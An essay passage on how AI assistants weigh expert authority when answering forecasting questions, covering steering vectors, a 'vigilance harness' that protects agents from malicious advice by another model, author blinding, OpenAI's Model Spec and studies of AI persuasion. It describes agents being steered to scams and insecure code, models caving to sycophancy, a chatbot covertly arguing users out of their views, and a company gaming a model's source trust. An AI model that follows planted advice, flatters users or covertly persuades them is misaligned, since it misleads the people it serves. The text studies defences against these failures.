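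A source's reliability can also change. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on all four of the AI questions that had resolved, so a model trained on those results might learn to move every forecast earlier. That correction would be harmful if progress slowed, or if forecasters had already made it themselves. A company that knew an assistant trusted sources with good records could also publish a hundred safe predictions and then one that served its interests. Developers would have to keep retraining the model on recent outcomes and testing it on later ones, but forecasts about 2050 won't resolve until today's outcomes are decades old.

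### Subtracting authority from the activations

Some remedies change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Mammen and colleagues wanted to know whether models represent expertise in a way that researchers could switch off. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions in each of three fields, in styles ranging from a professor's to a high-school student's, without saying who was speaking. A professor-style answer called CRISPR "a genome-editing technology derived from the bacterial immune system", while the student's version compared it to find-and-replace in a word processor. They then averaged the difference between the activations for the two styles to get a direction they could subtract from the model's activations.

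Subtracting it made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong answer and moved their accuracy back towards its level without any endorsement. Adding it made endorsements from low-ranking people more persuasive. But subtraction would also restore unaided accuracy if it made models give physicians' endorsements no weight at all, and the researchers don't report what it does when the physician is right. In their earlier tests, a correct endorsement from a physician raised one model's accuracy by 38 points, a gain that would disappear if the model ignored physicians.

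There is reason to expect a loss, as occurred when Shapira and colleagues pruned weights to reduce sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested subtracting a direction for agreement with users, which did the most harm where the model had been least sycophantic. With neutral wording, the model had been sycophantic only 5% of the time, but subtraction cut its agreement with correct facts by 30%. With casual wording, where it had been sycophantic 93% of the time, the cut was 3%. Subtracting a direction derived from expert style has an additional risk, because technical precision is often part of a good argument.

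### Keeping the advice away from the judge

Developers can also control what a model reads before it forms a view. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* on agents (models that carry out tasks). The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best offer on a marketplace that included a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model gave them advice that was sometimes helpful and sometimes malicious. The study used six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8.

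The researchers tried warning the model that the advice might be manipulative, and they also tried a program they call a vigilance harness. The harness makes three separate calls to the model. One extracts the recommended action from the advice, another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the arguments for it, and a third chooses an action without seeing any advice. The harness follows the advisor only if its estimate of the advisor's trustworthiness exceeds its estimate of the model's own ability.

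| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.6% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

With no advice, the agents completed 71.2% of the tasks. The harness therefore removed most of the harm of bad advice but also most of the benefit of good advice. On these figures, the harness is the best option only when between about 61% and 68% of the advice is helpful. Below that range, the agent does better ignoring the advisor, and above it, the agent does better with no protection. These thresholds are rough because the experiment had only 24 tasks.

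The harness's formula explains much of this. Trust starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.5 + 0.25*v*² after a favourable rating *v*. With the model's own ability set at 0.71, the harness follows the first piece of advice it disagrees with only if the recommended action is rated above about 0.92. If the ability is set at 0.75 or more, no rating is high enough. Lowering the setting to 0.5 raised success with helpful advice in the code and shopping tasks to 100% and 93%, but reduced success with malicious advice to 55% and 58%.

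The ratings were good. Helpful actions scored 0.54 on average and malicious ones −0.47, so models that had followed bad advice could often identify it as bad when they didn't see the persuasion. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in written reasoning. An untrained model was asked how a fast-moving spaceship's clocks appear from Earth. It correctly worked out that they run slow, then noted that "authoritative analysis" recommended the other option and switched. If it had recorded its answer before seeing the recommendation, someone could have asked it to defend the change.

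### Judging the essay before seeing the name

For forecasts, a developer could use a similar procedure with two passes.

1. A separate program replaces the author's name, title, employer and other identifying details with neutral words, and merges repeated reports of the same statement.
2. The assistant reads the edited text, notes which premises it has checked and which it has had to take on trust, and records a probability.
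3. It then sees the names. It can change its estimate only by identifying something the name bears on, such as an unchecked premise, evidence the author may be holding back or an interest in being believed, and by stating a likelihood ratio for it.
4. The program multiplies the recorded odds by that ratio and rejects any final estimate that doesn't match.

Suppose the assistant gives the forecast in the unknown writer's essay 20% on the first pass, then applies the earlier ratio of 1.5 for the executive's bare statement and moves to 27%. To reach 45% instead, it would need a ratio of about 3.3. It would have to explain why the executive was over three times as likely to say this if the forecast were true than if it were false, and a user could challenge that explanation.

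Unlike consistency training, this lets the model use the name where it is informative. But the model may recognise the author even with the name removed, as GPT-4o-mini did with most of the *PNAS* papers. Famous forecasters are easier to recognise, so the first pass may still favour them. A developer could ask the model to guess the author after it has recorded its estimate, and treat the estimate as unblinded if the guess is right.

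A forecaster's writing style can also signal prestige. The direction that Mammen and colleagues derived from writing style alone weakened the influence of job titles, which suggests that models represent an expert's style and an expert's rank in partly the same way. A program could rewrite every essay in one plain style before the first pass, but it might drop a qualification or repair a weak step. Comparing estimates for the original and rewritten versions would show how much the style mattered.

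Some details identify the forecaster and also matter to the argument. For example, "In our internal tests, error rates halved in six months" means little to a reader who doesn't know whose tests they were. The program should keep the claim and mark its origin as unknown, and the assistant should wait until the second pass to check that premise.

Models don't always report what influenced them, so in the second pass an assistant could pick a ratio to fit an estimate it had already settled on. It could also defend its first estimate and become as resistant to changing it as the harness is. The vigilance experiment tested only part of this procedure, on tasks with known answers, so developers would still need to run the whole procedure through the four-prompt test and the test with sound and false objections.

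## What an assistant should tell someone who asks

Suppose the assistant in the two-forecast case estimates 20% from the essay's argument, then raises that to 27% after counting the executive's statement. It would be lying if it told the user 60%, but it can be honest without volunteering 27% to everyone who mentions the subject. It can report other people's views, give its own, or explain how it reached its estimate. These answers can all be true and still leave the user believing different things.

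### Four replies to one question

The user asked what to believe. A cautious assistant might describe the spread of opinion and stop:

> Forecasters disagree, and nobody can yet show who is right. Some heads of AI companies expect this by 2028, your essayist favours the mid-2030s, and many experts expect it later still.

Every sentence in the reply is accurate, and it leaves the judgement to the user, which keeps the assistant's own errors and any slant towards its developer's interests out of the verdict. But it creates a false balance by giving an interview remark without reasons the same space as forty pages of argument. A user who can't tell them apart may settle on a date halfway between. The reply also leaves out what the assistant found when it checked the essay's calculations.

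It could instead adopt an aggregate forecast:

> The best guide is a large panel of experts and skilled forecasters. Their median date is about 2050, so 2028 is very unlikely.

Median forecasts did well in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and an aggregate doesn't depend on one model's reading of one essay. But an assistant that adopts the panel's answer also adopts its errors, and similar forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. This reply also omits the panel's assumption that the milestone will arrive this century, and it misstates a forecast about the top tenth of professionals as one about most of them.

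An assistant that trusts its own reading would say:

> I put the chance at about 20%. The essay's calculations hold up, and I see no strong reason to expect AI's remaining failures to disappear within two years.

This answers the question and uses the only detailed argument available. Models now forecast about as well as professionals on questions that resolve within a few months, so their judgement deserves some respect. It deserves less on a question like this one, where nobody has tested it. An assistant that gives only the figure of 20% sounds more certain than it should, because it doesn't mention the premises it couldn't check or say that the estimate leaves out whatever the executive may know.

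The last option is to itemise the estimate:

> I'd put the chance at about one in four. Based on the essay's argument alone, I'd say 20%, assuming that progress continues at its recent pace, which I can't check. The executive gave no reasons but may know of unpublished results, so I add a few percentage points. If you think the executive's statement is just marketing, 20% is the better estimate.

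With this breakdown, a user who distrusts executives can subtract the executive's contribution, and one who had already allowed for it won't count it twice. The breakdown makes the answer longer, but the serious objection is false precision, because the likelihood ratio of 1.5 behind those "few points" was invented. With a ratio of 3, the answer would be 43%. If the assistant kept the ratio at 1.5 but started from 10% or 30% instead of 20%, it would reach 14% or 39%. It would therefore be more honest to say "about one in four" than 27%, and more honest still to say "somewhere between 15% and 40%". The breakdown is also of little use if the assistant makes it up afterwards, so the assistant should record an estimate before it sees the names.

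The itemised reply is the best default for a user who asks what to believe, provided it stays about this short. It can include the spread of opinion in a sentence, but the spread alone doesn't show how the assistant weighed the evidence.

### An engineer, a journalist and a student

An engineer who measures how often AI systems fail at accounting already knows that forecasters disagree. The panel's median may partly reflect her own opinion or her colleagues'. An answer of 20% with no explanation helps her little more, because she can't tell which of her findings it already reflects. The itemised reply shows her which assumption the assistant couldn't check. If she has better data on it, the assistant can redo the calculation with her figures.

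Suppose a journalist asks when the executive expects AI to outperform professionals, and asks nothing else. He wants a date and the exact wording and occasion of the forecast. All four replies answer a question he didn't ask. The assistant should still mention anything that changes what the forecast means, such as a narrow definition of the work involved, because leaving it out would misreport the executive's view. The assistant's own estimate of 27% is not part of that view, so the assistant can leave it out unless he asks for it.

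Suppose a student has until Friday to enrol on an accounting course that costs $12,000. The course will raise her earnings by $40,000 if AI does not outperform most professionals by the end of 2028, and by nothing if it does. On average, the course pays off as long as the AI forecast has less than a 70% chance of coming true. She should therefore enrol whether the right figure is 20%, 27% or 43%, and the assistant would help her most by saying so in two sentences without mentioning the executive.

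If the course costs $30,000, the break-even chance falls to 25%. The course gains her $2,000 on average at 20% and loses her $800 at 27%. The assistant should tell her that her decision now depends on how far she trusts the executive, and that the choice is close enough that a mistake in the estimate would cost her little on average. The spread of opinion would not have helped her decide in either case, and relying on the panel's forecast of 2050 would have led her to take the expensive course for a poor reason.

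### What OpenAI's rules settle

OpenAI's published rules for its models cover objectivity, uncertainty and flattery, so they might settle which of these replies a model should give. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026. It has five underlying values, two of which matter most here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty and transparency as requiring a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and doubts, and human agency as leaving people better able to understand their situation and make their own choices.

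To put such values into practice, the version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier required the assistant to present the strongest arguments for each significant view on topics with several perspectives. It also required the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. Acceptance and support conflict in the two-forecast case, where the executive's date may be far more widely accepted but the essayist offers far more support.

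Under the 2025 rules, the assistant was supposed to express doubt whenever that should affect what the user does, and predictions were listed as one source of doubt. By default, it was to use phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only if asked. That default suits casual questions, but here the user needs to distinguish 20% from 27%, and "unlikely" describes both. A user who asks how likely the forecast is to come true has arguably asked for a percentage.

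OpenAI also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking works for a question with a known answer, such as the population of Paraguay. But a forecast of "about one in four" may be exactly what the evidence supports, and it is not a hedged version of some better answer.

The rule against sycophancy is clearer. The factual content of a reply shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the assistant shouldn't change its position just to agree. It shouldn't raise its estimate to please a user who likes the 2028 date, but it may raise it if the user supplies evidence. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that an August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should treat false or unsupported premises. For example, if a user asks which career to choose "now that AI is replacing accountants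 by 2028", an assistant that simply recommends one has accepted the executive's date without discussing it.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), "Seek the truth together", a main section of the earlier rules, called for assistants to balance avoiding an agenda with understanding the user's goals, clarifying what is uncertain and criticising where appropriate. An assistant that only reports the range of opinion avoids an agenda but neglects the rest.

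It isn't entirely clear how much of this detail still applies, since the October 2026 revision retired much of the guidance on style. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that several rules already determine the answers to many of the added examples, so those examples don't teach a model how to handle hard cases.

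The two forecasts are a hard case in that sense. The rules exclude flattery, feigned certainty and refusing to discuss the subject. They allow both a fair account of the spread and an estimate with its basis stated, though transparency and human agency both favour the estimate. Anthropic has pointed out that training signals become mixed when a developer's principles conflict and no rule sets their priority. Two models trained on the same rules could then answer this user differently.

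Other developers publish rules too, and their models follow them imperfectly. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other models to write the questions and judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. Those models are long out of date, and the three sets of rules differ, so you can't use the figures to rank the companies. But OpenAI describes its Spec as partly a target that its released models don't yet fully meet.

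OpenAI has also promised never to deliberately compromise objectivity through system messages, the hidden instructions in its own products. This matters for forecasts about AI because the company has a stake in them. The promise doesn't cover bias that a model picked up by accident in training.

### How far an answer moves people

An assistant's choice of reply matters because it can change what users think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that conversation can change people's views substantially. AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's agreement with British policy proposals in typed conversations that lasted about 14 minutes. The AI beat champion debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared for hours.

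Much of the AI's advantage came from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the experiment, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which partners were making things up.

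A long reply might defeat the purpose of itemising an estimate, because thirty supporting facts could convince a user through quantity alone. Two or three claims that the user can check are better.

The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a user who consults an assistant every week would keep renewing it.

Those systems were instructed to persuade, and the participants had agreed to a conversation on the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to daily life by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks,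 support for a $1,500 monthly payment had moved by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader three-question measure showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert arguments failed partly because they rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was supposed to influence never saw a mention. Those who saw one changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

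The user with two forecasts has already raised the subject and wants an answer, so the assistant has an opening to influence them. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues resembles this situation more closely. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced account. The favourable version left attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more positive, and 0.10 three weeks later. An assistant's choice between a view and a balanced summary can therefore have a modest but lasting effect. None of these experiments measured what happens when a user asks for a probability and gets an honest one. Such a user may have no firm opinion to defend, which could make the effect larger.

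The size of the effect also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Among the models, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

Openness can make an assistant less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to, although 95.7% of its claims met the study's standard for accuracy. Similarly, if an assistant tells users that part of an estimate rests on trust in an executive, they might rely on that part less, as they should, but they might also discount the part that rests on a sound argument.

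An assistant that keeps its estimate to itself can still affect what a user believes. She may keep the executive's forecast of 2028 because it is the one date she remembers, when the assistant could have told her that the executive gave no reasons for it. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI counted selective omission as a way of steering people and called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda". For a single user, then, silence can't be assumed to be safer than giving an estimate. The better argument for silence concerns what happens when millions of people ask.

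### One estimate for millions of people

When many people make separate mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out in the average. Suppose each person's estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* estimates then has a typical error of

√(σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]).

If each person's error has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of a thousand people whose errors are unrelated is typically off by 0.6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is typically off by 10 points, the same as the average of four people whose errors are unrelated.

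Now suppose an assistant's estimate has a typical error of 10 points and all thousand people adopt it. Each person is twice as accurate as before, but the error of their average has risen from 0.6 points to 10. Advice that makes each user more accurate can thus make the public's average forecast less accurate. Using several assistants wouldn't help much if they all give nearly the same answer, as they do on the risk of catastrophe.

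This loss depends on people's estimates having been independent to begin with. If they had all read the same headline about the executive, their errors might have had a correlation of 0.25, and their average would already have been off by 10 points. Adopting the assistant's estimate would then make each person more accurate without making the group's average less accurate. AI timelines are probably closer to this second case, because a few famous people's dates reach nearly everyone.

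A shared estimate can also distort the evidence. Suppose researchers who thought for themselves would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average, while assistants say 10%. If nine in ten respondents to the next survey repeat an assistant's figure, the survey average will be 11%. New assistants may learn that figure, and if people keep copying at the same rate, the next average will be 11.9%. The error shrinks very slowly, and each survey seems to be new evidence for the assistants' estimate. If only four in ten respondents copied, the averages would be 16% and then 18.4%, so the size of the error depends mainly on how many people still work out an answer themselves.

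Survey organisers can limit the damage by asking respondents whether they consulted an assistant, and by separately reporting the answers of those who didn't. Assistants should treat a survey that doesn't make this distinction as weaker evidence than its number of respondents suggests.

Itemised replies help here too, because users who disagree about the executive or the pace of progress will reach different numbers. An assistant can also ask what the user thinks before giving its own figure. It should skip this for the student with a Friday deadline, who may find the question tiresome. For someone who is merely curious, asking takes one message, and the answer may include a reason the assistant hadn't considered.
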